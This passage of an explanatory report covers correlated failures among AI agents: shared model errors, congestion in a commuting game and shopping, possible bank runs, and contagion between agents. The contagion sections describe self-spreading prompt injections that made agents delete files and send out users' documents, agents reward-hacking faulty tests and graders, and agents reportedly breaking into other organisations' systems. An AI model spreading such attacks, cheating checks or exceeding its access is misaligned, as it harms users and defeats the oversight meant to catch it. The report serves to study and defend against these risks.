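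To see what the first pair of figures would mean for someone with a backup agent, suppose each agent fails at 10% of tasks. When the main agent fails, the backup would succeed:

- 90% of the time if their errors were independent;
- about 49% of the time if it came from a different provider;
- about 42% of the time if it came from the same provider.

A backup model that succeeds at half of the tasks the first model fails is well worth having, provided the user notices the failure. Most of that benefit comes from having a second model, and choosing one from another company adds only a little.

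Adding more agents also has a limit. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. No scheme for choosing among their answers could have solved those problems. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, all the models failed on 12.7%. Errors in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so the true rates could be somewhat lower. Errands are more like the open-ended questions, because users don't give an agent a list of options that includes the right answer.

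Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine this limit. For example, three agents might each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. If the number of failures is always zero or two, they never all fail together. If it is always one or three, they all fail together a quarter of the time. In Chen's maths test, a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the problems, less than half the actual figure.

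Results in programming are similar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

A provider could also train several models itself and give different ones to different users. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this can work, using a mathematical model of systems that sort things into two categories. If errors come from chance in training, training again on the same data can produce a model with different errors. If the data lack an entire group of cases, every model trained on them may fail on that group, and only more data will help. For example, every version of a travel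 agent trained without examples of passengers who need a wheelchair could fail those passengers.

All of these studies measure lasting errors on fixed sets of questions. Faulty updates and broken connectors are different, and for those the effect of switching has to be worked out from how the services are built:

| Shared source | Would another provider help? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Partly, and it varies a lot between pairs of models | Measurements on question sets |
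| Faulty update | Probably, if the other agent uses a different underlying model and software | Reasoning |
| Broken connector | Not if both agents use the same connector | Reasoning |

Switching to another company's model may therefore be most useful against faulty updates, which the studies don't cover. Two companies' models can share many weaknesses and still be unlikely to get a bad update at the same time. But a different brand doesn't guarantee a different model, because many products run on the same few models. A provider can also limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a few users first.

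*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends remeasuring the correlation between models whenever one changes. Users can't do that, but a provider or an independent tester could give the same few hundred errands to several competing agents every day and publish how many failed together. Because the errands would stay the same, a sudden jump in one agent's failures would suggest an update, and a jump in several agents' failures on the same day, a shared cause.

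## What happens when many agents respond to the same information?

A daily test of competing agents would miss one kind of shared failure, which can happen even when every agent works correctly. Suppose a storm closes an airport overnight and 300 stranded passengers each ask an agent to get them home by noon. The agents read the same timetable and choose the same 6 a.m. flight, which has 40 free seats. Each choice is sensible, but 260 passengers don't get on the flight, while seats on a slower route through another city stay empty.

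This congestion does little harm if the agents learn at once that the flight is full and can book the slower route instead. It does more harm when people discover it too late to take another route, as drivers in a traffic jam do.

### Fifty agents and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, measured congestion with a commuting game. Every day, N drivers each choose one of two identical roads. If n drivers choose a road, their trip takes:

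20 + 80n/N minutes

With 50 drivers split evenly, every trip takes 20 + 80 × 25/50 = 60 minutes. No driver gains by switching alone, because the other road would then have 26 drivers and take 61.6 minutes.

If 47 drivers choose one road and three choose the other:

- the 47 each take 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes;
- the three each take 20 + 80 × 3/50 = 24.8 minutes;
- the average is (47 × 95.2 + 3 × 24.8)/50, or about 91 minutes.

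The uneven split adds 31 minutes to the average driver's trip. If a share p of the drivers takes one road, the average trip is 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes. Because the imbalance is squared, a small one adds little time, and a 30 to 20 split adds only 1.6 minutes.

A 47 to 3 split should not last, because any driver on the crowded road who switched alone would arrive in 26.4 minutes, saving 69 minutes.

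The researchers ran the game with 50 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Each agent saw its own road and travel time for the previous five days and was instructed to consider how others might react to the same information. The researchers varied a daily broadcast to all the agents and ran each version ten times, with each run lasting 60 days. The travel times below are medians of the ten runs.

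| Daily broadcast | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all changed roads every day, taking the jam with them |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | Swung between the roads, less and less widely |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | Stayed close to an even split |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on the same road |

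Drivers who tossed a coin each morning would have done better than all four groups, with an expected average of 60.8 minutes.

The warning's prediction proved wrong because the agents acted on it. They expected others to move to the emptier road, so they stayed where they were, and that road remained empty. In one run, 89% of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although a model's stated reasons don't prove how it made the choice. When the researchers extended the ten runs that included the warning to 100 days, the pattern persisted in all of them. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning helped only a little, cutting the average trip to 86 minutes.

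Replacing the warning with travel times alone broke the pattern, but not immediately. On the first day, at least 96% of the agents chose the emptier road, which moved the jam there. Over the following weeks, travel times fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

Warning a few of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20, where the unwarned agents received yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 80 with 15 warned and 95 with everyone warned. The two groups' choices partly offset each other, because agents with the travel times chose the emptier road too often, about 70% of the time, while warned agents chose it only about 4% of the time. If 30% of the agents receive the warning, the expected share on that road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%.

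### Would other models do the same?

The warning affected models from two other companies in the same direction but much less strongly, adding about three minutes to the average trip for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and about five for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither model's agents locked onto one road. The warning made them avoid the emptier road more often, which by itself would have added 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini. But it also made the split between the roads vary less from day to day, which saved 9.8 and 5.4 minutes.

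Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering also helped. Warned groups then averaged 70 or 75 minutes, depending on the amount of reasoning, compared with 92 without it. But results from a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, suggest that more capable agents may not solve the problem. At its default reasoning setting, Luna's agents got stuck on one road in all ten runs, with average trips of around 90 minutes. Five of those runs used the tip without the warning, a setup that had worked well for the older model.

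The experiment is good evidence that a shared message can push similar agents into a harmful pattern, and that the size of the effect is hard to predict from a model's age or ability. It is weaker evidence about real traffic, because the game had only two roads and the instruction to think about other drivers may have encouraged second-guessing. Ezaki and colleagues also did not test groups that combine different models, and a city full of personal agents would probably have such a mix.

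### People took the empty road

When 240 people played the same game in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips, they stayed close to an even split. Their trips averaged about 62 minutes, both with yesterday's travel times and with the tip and warning. In GPT-5.4 mini groups of the same size, trips averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

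People's habits varied far more than the agents'. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced. When given the warning, 11 of 120 people chose the emptier road on fewer than 10% of days, compared with 98 of 100 agents. The researchers consider this variety a plausible reason for people's better result, though the experiment did not isolate its effect.

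Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents, in 24 groups that all received the tip and warning:

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

When the group had 15 agents and five people, the people chose the road the agents avoided 91% of the time. They apparently didn't need to know how many agents were in the group, since their average guess at the share of agents was between 63% and 69% whether the true share was 25% or 75%. But five people were too few to balance 15 agents. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the agents' trip takes 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the people's takes 40.

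The whole-group average of 71 minutes does not show that gap. If agents behaved this way outside a game, people who delegated would be worse off, while those who chose for themselves would benefit. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test. Results were more encouraging in the groups with only five agents, because people's choices kept trips short for everyone.

### Many shoppers, one page of products

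Shopping agents also respond to shared information when they look at the same product page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose products for a typical person. Each page showed eight products in shuffled positions. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, and the other two models each chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands made no sales.

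A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the agents chose it. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column and Claude the middle two. The study's estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one about 37% of the time and Claude about 11%, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also persisted when the page was replaced with a plain list of data, which is closer to what a connector would supply.

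A model update can therefore change what thousands of people buy. When the researchers replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the products' market shares shifted substantially, and a preference for the bottom row became a preference for the top one. Suppose agents buy 1,000 fitness watches a day from one shop, and an update cuts one watch's share from 45% to 25%, a drop as large as the gap between Claude and the other models. The watch's daily sales fall from 450 to 250, although neither the watch nor the customers have changed. Its seller is left with unsold stock, and another seller may run out.

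Sellers can also learn to exploit agents' preferences. When another AI model rewrote a product's description using competitors' sales data, the product gained significant market share in a quarter of the experiments.

These figures apply more to vague instructions than to careful ones. A user who asks for a waterproof watch under $80 leaves her agent fewer choices. The models date from 2025, so the specific products they favoured don't indicate what current agents buy. Newer models in the study were better at obeying a budget or choosing the right colour, but agents could still all choose the same acceptable watch.

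Agents can also affect the information that later shoppers use. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model and simulations in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026). They proved that making searches easier improves the market's information in the long run. More thorough searches can make that information worse if the shopping platform records only whether a seller passed an agent's checks. A caterer who was busy on one date then looks the same as one who cannot cater for an allergy, so later agents may stop considering a caterer who would suit many of their users.

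### Following the crowd and thinking alike

A study of financial trading seems to contradict these results, because AI models followed the crowd less than people did. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) used four language models to repeat an experiment originally run with 32 finance professionals. Traders decide whether to buy or sell an asset that may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees what earlier traders did. Traders herd when they ignore their own signal to follow the others.

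The models acted on their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. When the models ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles.

Ignoring the crowd was sometimes a mistake. Hansen and Lee (2026), presenting the same work again, describe a case in which earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Given a negative signal, Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 30 and sold. It should have bought, because the asset was worth 83 once the earlier purchases were also counted as evidence. When the researchers added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions.

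Herding and identical private reasoning can both lead many agents to make the same trade, but they work differently. A herding trader copies others despite having different information, while agents that reason identically can act alike without seeing one another. Suppose 100 agents never copy one another and always trust their own signals, each of which is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, about 70 agents will buy a good asset and 30 will sell it. If all 100 get their signal from the same bulletin, they will all buy or all sell.

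Hansen and Lee gave their traders separate signals and explicitly left the effects of a shared model to other research, so their result is compatible with the traffic jams, where everyone received the same message. The agents on the roads weren't copying one another either. They caused the jams because each tried to avoid the crowd it expected.

Later market simulations are less reassuring. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models in simulated asset markets and found that mixtures of models could produce large price swings without any outside shock. Agents that made more money sometimes made the swings worse.

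### Appointments and scarce tickets

The idea that agents could cause congestion in medical appointments is conjecture. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask more generally whether agents searching on people's behalf could cause enough congestion to cancel out the benefit of easier searching, but they leave the question open.

When many agents choose the same provider, the outcome might depend on how the provider handles the excess requests and whether the agents then try elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 patients want a skin check next week, and two clinics have 500 openings each. If 940 agents choose the clinic with better reviews, it won't have room for 440 of the patients. If it turns them away immediately and their agents try the other clinic, everyone still gets an appointment. If it puts them on a waiting list and their agents don't try the other clinic, 440 openings there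 go unused.

Crowding for tickets to a single concert changes who gets in, but not how many people do. Resellers have used bots for years, so ticket sellers have already seen what fast software can do. The effect of personal agents is conjecture, but simple arithmetic shows how it could work. Suppose 50,000 fans want 10,000 tickets, so each has a 20% chance. If 5,000 of them have agents that always buy before a person can, those 5,000 all get tickets, and everyone else's chance falls to 11%. Once all the fans have equally fast agents, each is back to a 20% chance. Every fan had a good reason to get an agent, but together they have gained nothing, and anyone still buying by hand would have almost no chance.

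### Could agents speed up a bank run?

Bank deposits are the most serious example. In a speech in Milan on November 16, 2026, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that an agent could move its user's money as soon as it spotted a better interest rate or a sign that a bank was unstable (Infobae, *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas*, 2026). If many customers had similar agents, a bank run could unfold in minutes, before the bank or its regulators could respond. This concern includes legitimate agents acting for real customers (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

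Moving money to earn a better interest rate would work differently from fleeing a weak bank. In September, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, put the average rate on American current accounts at 0.1%, compared with 3% to 5% at some newer competitors, according to BTC-ECHO's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten*. On $10,000, that is the difference between $10 and at least $300 a year. Most people don't bother to move their money, but an agent could do it for them.

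World Journal's *AI協助家庭理財追高利* reports that American households hold $5.4 trillion in these accounts and in cash. If agents moved 5% of that, or $270 billion, households would earn more interest, but banks would lose cheap money that they use to make loans. Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar* reports that Bank of America analysts are less worried because they expect banks to develop their own AI tools. Banks could also raise their deposit rates, which would slow the outflow but hurt their profits.

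A run can destroy a bank that would otherwise survive. A bank with $100 million in deposits might keep $20 million in cash and lend out the other $80 million, but selling those loans in a hurry would raise only $56 million. The bank can easily pay customers who withdraw $10 million. If everyone withdraws at once, it can raise only $76 million, and the last customers in the queue lose $24 million. A customer who expects others to withdraw therefore has good reason to go first, even if the bank is otherwise sound.

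The traffic experiment can't show whether agents would do this, because drivers benefit from doing the opposite of what others do, while depositors in a bank run benefit from doing the same thing sooner. The experiment does support one part of the scenario, that similar agents can react almost unanimously to a prediction about other people's behaviour.

Hansen and Lee's main result is somewhat reassuring, because their models mostly ignored what others were doing. But an instruction to get the best return and keep a user's savings safe is closer to the profit-maximising guidance, which did produce herding. Hansen and Lee also note that withdrawing from an insolvent bank can be rational and justified. Nagaraj and Lee's theoretical work suggests that the total harm in such a run grows when each agent's actions depend more heavily on what the others do.

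Deposit insurance is a strong reason to doubt this scenario for households. A customer whose savings are fully insured has little reason to join a bank run, and a well-informed agent should know that. Insured customers still have an incentive to move their money for a higher rate, so a steady drain of household deposits seems more likely than a sudden panic. Businesses with large uninsured balances would have more reason to run.

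Concern about technology-driven bank runs predates personal agents. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) considered ways to limit them and found no single remedy. Agents could make these runs even faster, because customers would no longer need to notice the news and order each transfer themselves.

Banks have observed much less so far. Barr said that large banks were already seeing AI agents try to act in customers' accounts, and could not confirm that the agents were genuine or had permission. He named no banks and gave no figures. This is evidence that agents are reaching bank accounts, but it doesn't show them moving deposits together. The Fed's survey for its November stability report is even less direct evidence. In it, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, but the worries CNA lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in AI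 companies' earnings.

Other central bankers have said less about household money. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, expected agents to carry out transactions for consumers in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, but was more immediately concerned about cyberattacks. The Business Times reports in *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* that the head of Singapore's central bank urged people not to give agents their financial account details, and that JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted other companies' agents.

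These restrictions, like Claude Duet's ban on moving money, make a run by household agents less likely for now. As access widens, banks could watch for early signs of one by checking whether agents' transfers cluster after a rate change or bad news. They would first need a way to distinguish agents' transfers from those customers make themselves.

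## Can a fault spread from one person's agent to another's?

Contagion occurs when a fault starts in one agent and reaches others because they read what it wrote. Agents that withdraw money after reading the same news are not an example, because they have not influenced one another. In 2026 researchers repeatedly produced contagion in simulations, including among assistants with separate users and private memories. There is much less evidence from products that people use.

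A fault spreads from one person's agent to another's only if the first agent takes in something wrong, keeps it in its memory or a saved file, and later puts it into a message or document that the second agent reads. Suppose a woman's agent misreads the date of a family reunion and saves the wrong one. When she asks it to send her brother the travel plans, it includes that date. His agent reads the plans, saves the date and books his hotel for the wrong weekend. If each of the three steps happens half the time, an agent that encounters a fault passes it on only one time in eight.

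An accidental error like this contains nothing that makes the next agent repeat it. The wrong date spreads only as far as people have a reason to mention the reunion, and any relative who knows the right date can stop it. A deliberate attack is more dangerous because someone has written the text to make an agent obey it and pass it on, a self-spreading form of prompt injection. Agents can also learn misconduct without an attacker, when one sees another break a rule successfully and does the same. Researchers have mostly tested attacks and misconduct, so estimates of how far ordinary mistakes spread are still largely guesses.

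### When does a fault keep spreading?

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak with a reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. A simple version for agents is:

R = number of other agents reached × chance that each adopts the fault

Here "adopts" means that the agent takes in the fault, keeps it and is ready to pass it on. If each affected agent reaches 20 others and 4% of them adopt the fault, R is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. If 6% adopt it, R is 1.2. Starting with 100 affected agents, the number of newly affected agents in each later round would be:

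| Round | R = 0.8 | R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 249 |
| 10 | 11 | 619 |
| 20 | 1 | 3,834 |

With R at 0.8, the outbreak dies out after reaching about 500 agents, including the original 100. With R at 1.2, it keeps growing until unaffected agents start to run out. The difference between these outcomes is two points in the adoption rate, which a small test could easily miss.

R is an average, so chance matters at the start. A fault that begins in a single agent still dies out about two times in three when R is 1.2. R also doesn't measure how fast the fault spreads. Twenty rounds take 20 days if agents pass files on once a day, and 20 hours if they do so every hour.

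Protecting a fraction v of agents, so that they never adopt the fault, lowers R to R(1 − v). If R is 1.2, protecting a quarter of agents lowers it to 0.9, and protecting more than a sixth is enough to stop the growth. This also benefits people who haven't protected their agents.

The formula assumes that every agent has about the same number of contacts, which is rarely true. Suppose 90% of agents exchange files with 10 others each, and the remaining 10%, perhaps those of estate agents and school secretaries, exchange files with 110 each. The average is 20, so at 4% adoption the formula gives an R of 0.8. But the busy agents account for 55% of all contacts, which makes them more likely both to receive the fault and to spread it. The average agent that the fault reaches has 65 contacts, so R is actually about 2.6. Protecting the busy tenth of agents would lower R to about 0.2, while protecting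 a random tenth would lower it only to 2.3.

Contacts can also overlap, and then the fault spreads more slowly than the formula predicts. A family's agents mostly exchange messages with each other, so after a few rounds they are passing the fault to agents that already have it.

### Messages designed to spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for messages that agents would adopt and then persuade other agents to adopt. The researchers, several of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, had an AI model improve these messages over many generations. The results therefore show how well a message can spread when it is designed to, but not how often such messages would arise by chance.

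In one setting, six agents worked on a shared programming project, and one of them carried a message from the start. Some messages were mostly harmless, such as a devotion to whales, while others called for the supremacy of one country or of AI. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the devotion to whales, wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact researchers, but they did not adopt AI supremacy. Gemini 3 Flash agents adopted both. Messages spread much less well when they had to pass through an intermediary to reach the rest of the team.

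The other setting is closer to personal agents. Two agents, each with its own computer, could exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped their conversation, so only what they had saved in files survived, and each affected agent went on to meet new ones. Some messages in this setting called for a specific action, ranging from saving an advert for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. For these, the results depended heavily on where the agent had stored the instruction:

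| Agent carrying the instruction | Passed it on | Did not try, or failed to mention it | The other agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent, which the researchers had infected | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agents that saved it in the file they load at every start | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agents that saved it in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Of the later agents, 88% had saved it in the start-up file, so the average rate was about 50%. At that rate, each affected agent needs to meet only two others for R to reach 1. If it met 20, R would be 10, and more than 90% of agents would need protection. Real agents would rarely have 20 meetings like those in the experiment, where agents had almost nothing else to do and could talk at length with a single partner. Giving them tasks reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents focused on the work and failed to pass the message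 on. Telling them they were on a social network also reduced it, because they trusted strangers less.

Susceptibility varied widely between models, and more capable models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the instruction in its own start-up file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy in the programming team, but it was about as susceptible to messages that called for an action as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

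The formula also applies when some models are immune to a message. If half of an agent's contacts run on a model that never adopts a particular message, v is 0.5 and R is halved, even if nobody has installed a defence. Using a variety of models may therefore help more against contagion than against shared errors, provided that the immune models really are immune.

In the most encouraging result, the researchers stopped the action messages completely by adding a one-paragraph warning to the agents' standing instructions. The warning explained that some messages are designed to spread themselves and that agents should not comply with a request to do something and pass the request on. Some warned agents even persuaded the infected agent to clean up its own files. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to defeat the warning with more than 150 new messages over 15 generations, and none spread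 beyond the first recipient. They ran that test only on Claude Haiku 4.5 and accept that a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

The warning works because these messages must include an instruction to repeat them. It would not stop the wrong reunion date from spreading, because no one has asked any agent to spread it.

Messages that agents passed on through many meetings often changed. One first told agents that they owed their existence to American technology. By the later meetings, it had become a dull note about the hardware and operating system they ran on. The agents still passed it on, but it no longer served its original purpose. An accidental error could presumably change in the same way, which would make it harder to trace.

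### Assistants that never talk to each other

Most people's agents read documents that other people send, but don't chat with strangers' agents for ten turns. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether an attack can spread through such documents alone. It simulated 36 small worlds of three to 12 people, half set in workplaces, such as a customer support team, and half in private life, such as friends planning a party. Each person had an assistant with private memory and files. The assistants could not contact each other and acted only when their own users asked them to read, write or edit something.

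The researchers planted an attack in one document in each world. The attack carried a goal, such as promoting a soft drink or, in more harmful cases, repeatedly running software the attacker chose. All the assistants in a world used the same model.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs with a chain of at least two assistants | Runs with a chain of at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
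| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

Between 69% and 100% of clean assistants that read an infected document adopted the goal, depending on the model. Infected assistants often left the attack out of the documents they wrote, which limited the spread. Clean assistants came across the attack in only 18% to 55% of the documents they read. This was the main reason GPT-5.6 Luna did better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

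In three larger worlds of 30 people, with three infected documents at the start, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the GPT-5.6 Luna assistants and at least 90% of those using GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each assistant infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, R, then fell below 1 as the attack ran out of new assistants to infect.

Contact was as uneven as in the example of the busy agents. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, one document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and those passed the attack to eight more. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could catch the fault again from the next document. Checking the few most widely read documents would probably do more good than checking every file equally.

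These results are the closest to personal agents, but they show what a determined attacker could do under favourable conditions. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped tuning it for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second assistant. The main version of the attack also needed assistants that could send files to any server on the internet. Between 96% and 100% of infected assistants sent the attacker their users' documents. A version that relied only on the assistants' memories became less accurate at each hand-off.

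The tests used OpenClaw, open-source agent software that by default allows such connections and doesn't screen what an agent saves to memory. The study did not test the safeguards in Muse or Grok Bot. A user who read each document before sending it might also notice something odd, but the earlier evidence on how people check agents' work gives little reason to count on that.

### Cheating learned from teammates

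Misconduct can spread between agents even when nobody designs it to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could submit honest code, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

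In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat also raised the rate in other OpenAI models, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

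An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but that didn't fully solve the problem. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated anyway. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test they could not pass honestly.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Cheating spread somewhat further in networks with random links than in those where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other. The overlap argument predicts this difference, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

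The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. But among agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect had gone. A personal agent that keeps long histories of its work might keep a bad habit longer than one that saves only brief notes, though nobody has tested this.

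A similar case arose by accident at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents were working together on 71 open mathematical problems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), they had solved 37 in just under an hour when one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

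Both groups differ from people's personal agents in ways that probably made the spread easier. The agents were doing the same work, so a trick that helped one helped all of them, and they could find it in a shared place. In Vaid's experiments, the agents also could not pass by working honestly. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents by whether they have individual objectives. A planner and a reviewer on one programming team have different roles but serve a single goal, while agents for separate people pursue aims that can conflict. For example, an agent that got its user the last seat on a flight has no reason to tell another traveller's agent how it did so.

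Personal agents could still face similar conditions when many of them deal with the same company. Suppose an agent finds that falsely reporting a parcel as missing always brings a quick refund, and mentions this on a forum where agents exchange tips. Thousands of other agents with late parcels could see both the method and the proof that it works. This is conjecture, but a shop that paid such claims automatically would have the same role as the faulty test.

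### Has this happened among real users?

A few demonstrations have used commercial products or the models behind them. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that a hidden instruction in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot halve the figures in a financial report and copy the instruction into the new file, which could then infect the next report. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Måløy told Microsoft in March 2026 and published the finding in July, after two attempted fixes, the second of which lasted a day. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* notes that the instruction spreads only when someone uses Copilot with an infected file. Microsoft says it blocks malicious instructions at several points and advises customers to review what Copilot writes. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can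 Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* notes that Måløy's report contains no evidence of attacks on real organisations.

OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that GPT-Red, an AI system it uses to attack its own models, had found instructions that agents would copy into their emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the copying happened only in simulations. OpenAI's examples show a single agent copying the instruction but don't show a second agent picking it up, so they are weaker evidence of spread between agents than the Word experiment. The company plans to train future models to resist such copying.

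People are attempting the early steps outside the laboratory. Microsoft has seen many attempts to plant lasting recommendations in the memories of AI assistants, for example through links that users click. A risk assessment cited in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counted 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 18% of 228,684 Moltbook posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, but did not establish whether agents passed on any instructions they contained.

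Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for this kind of spread in Moltbook posts up to March 18, 2026. They found about 2,000 posts, from some 400 accounts, written to make other agents repeat them. In the largest campaign, seven accounts posted in sync, and some independent agents did as they asked. When the seven stopped, the others soon stopped too. An agent that read the original post might repeat it, but there was no sign that agents reading the repetition did so. One campaign, for a mock religion, continued briefly after its main promoter stopped, possibly because humans had taken an interest. The researchers also built a private copy of Moltbook, where their usual methods failed to produce a message that kept spreading.

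Misconduct has apparently spread between agents on live systems, but those agents belonged to one company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI says that in a separate incident, during security tests, its models communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into other organisations' systems. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour apparently spreading among agents through a message board, but argues that the board may have contributed little, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

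None of these reports documents a fault passing from one ordinary user's agent to a second person's and then to a third's. Such a chain could go unnoticed. The brother with the wrong hotel booking would blame his own agent or his sister, and neither sibling would think to report that a fault had spread. Providers are better placed to look, because they could search their logs for the same unusual text in the agent memories of unconnected users. But if the siblings' agents came from different companies, each company would see only its own agent's side of the exchange.

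## What happens when the agent service stops working?

When an agent service goes down, thousands of people notice within minutes, whereas a fault that passes from agent to agent may never be noticed. An outage can also do less harm than a service that keeps running but makes mistakes. If the traveller's agent won't load, she knows she still needs a seat and can phone the airline, but if it wrongly tells her she has one, she won't find out until she gets to the airport.

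Tasks that run unattended lose this advantage. When an agent that watches for urgent messages stops working, its user hears nothing, just as she would on a quiet day. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that the outage blocked chlorine alerts at a German theme park hotel, and 15 guests were injured. No AI agent was involved, but an agent trusted to pass on warnings could fail in the same way. A regular message saying "checked, nothing new" would help, because the user could notice when it didn't arrive.

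An agent can also give a wrong answer because of an outage. If its email connector returns an error and the agent reports that there are no new messages, the user has no reason to check her inbox.

### How one fault reaches many agents

An error message rarely tells a user where the fault is. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) lists the application, the login service, the cloud and the routing of internet traffic among the possibilities. Agents that look separate can share any of these layers, and recent outages have started in several of them:

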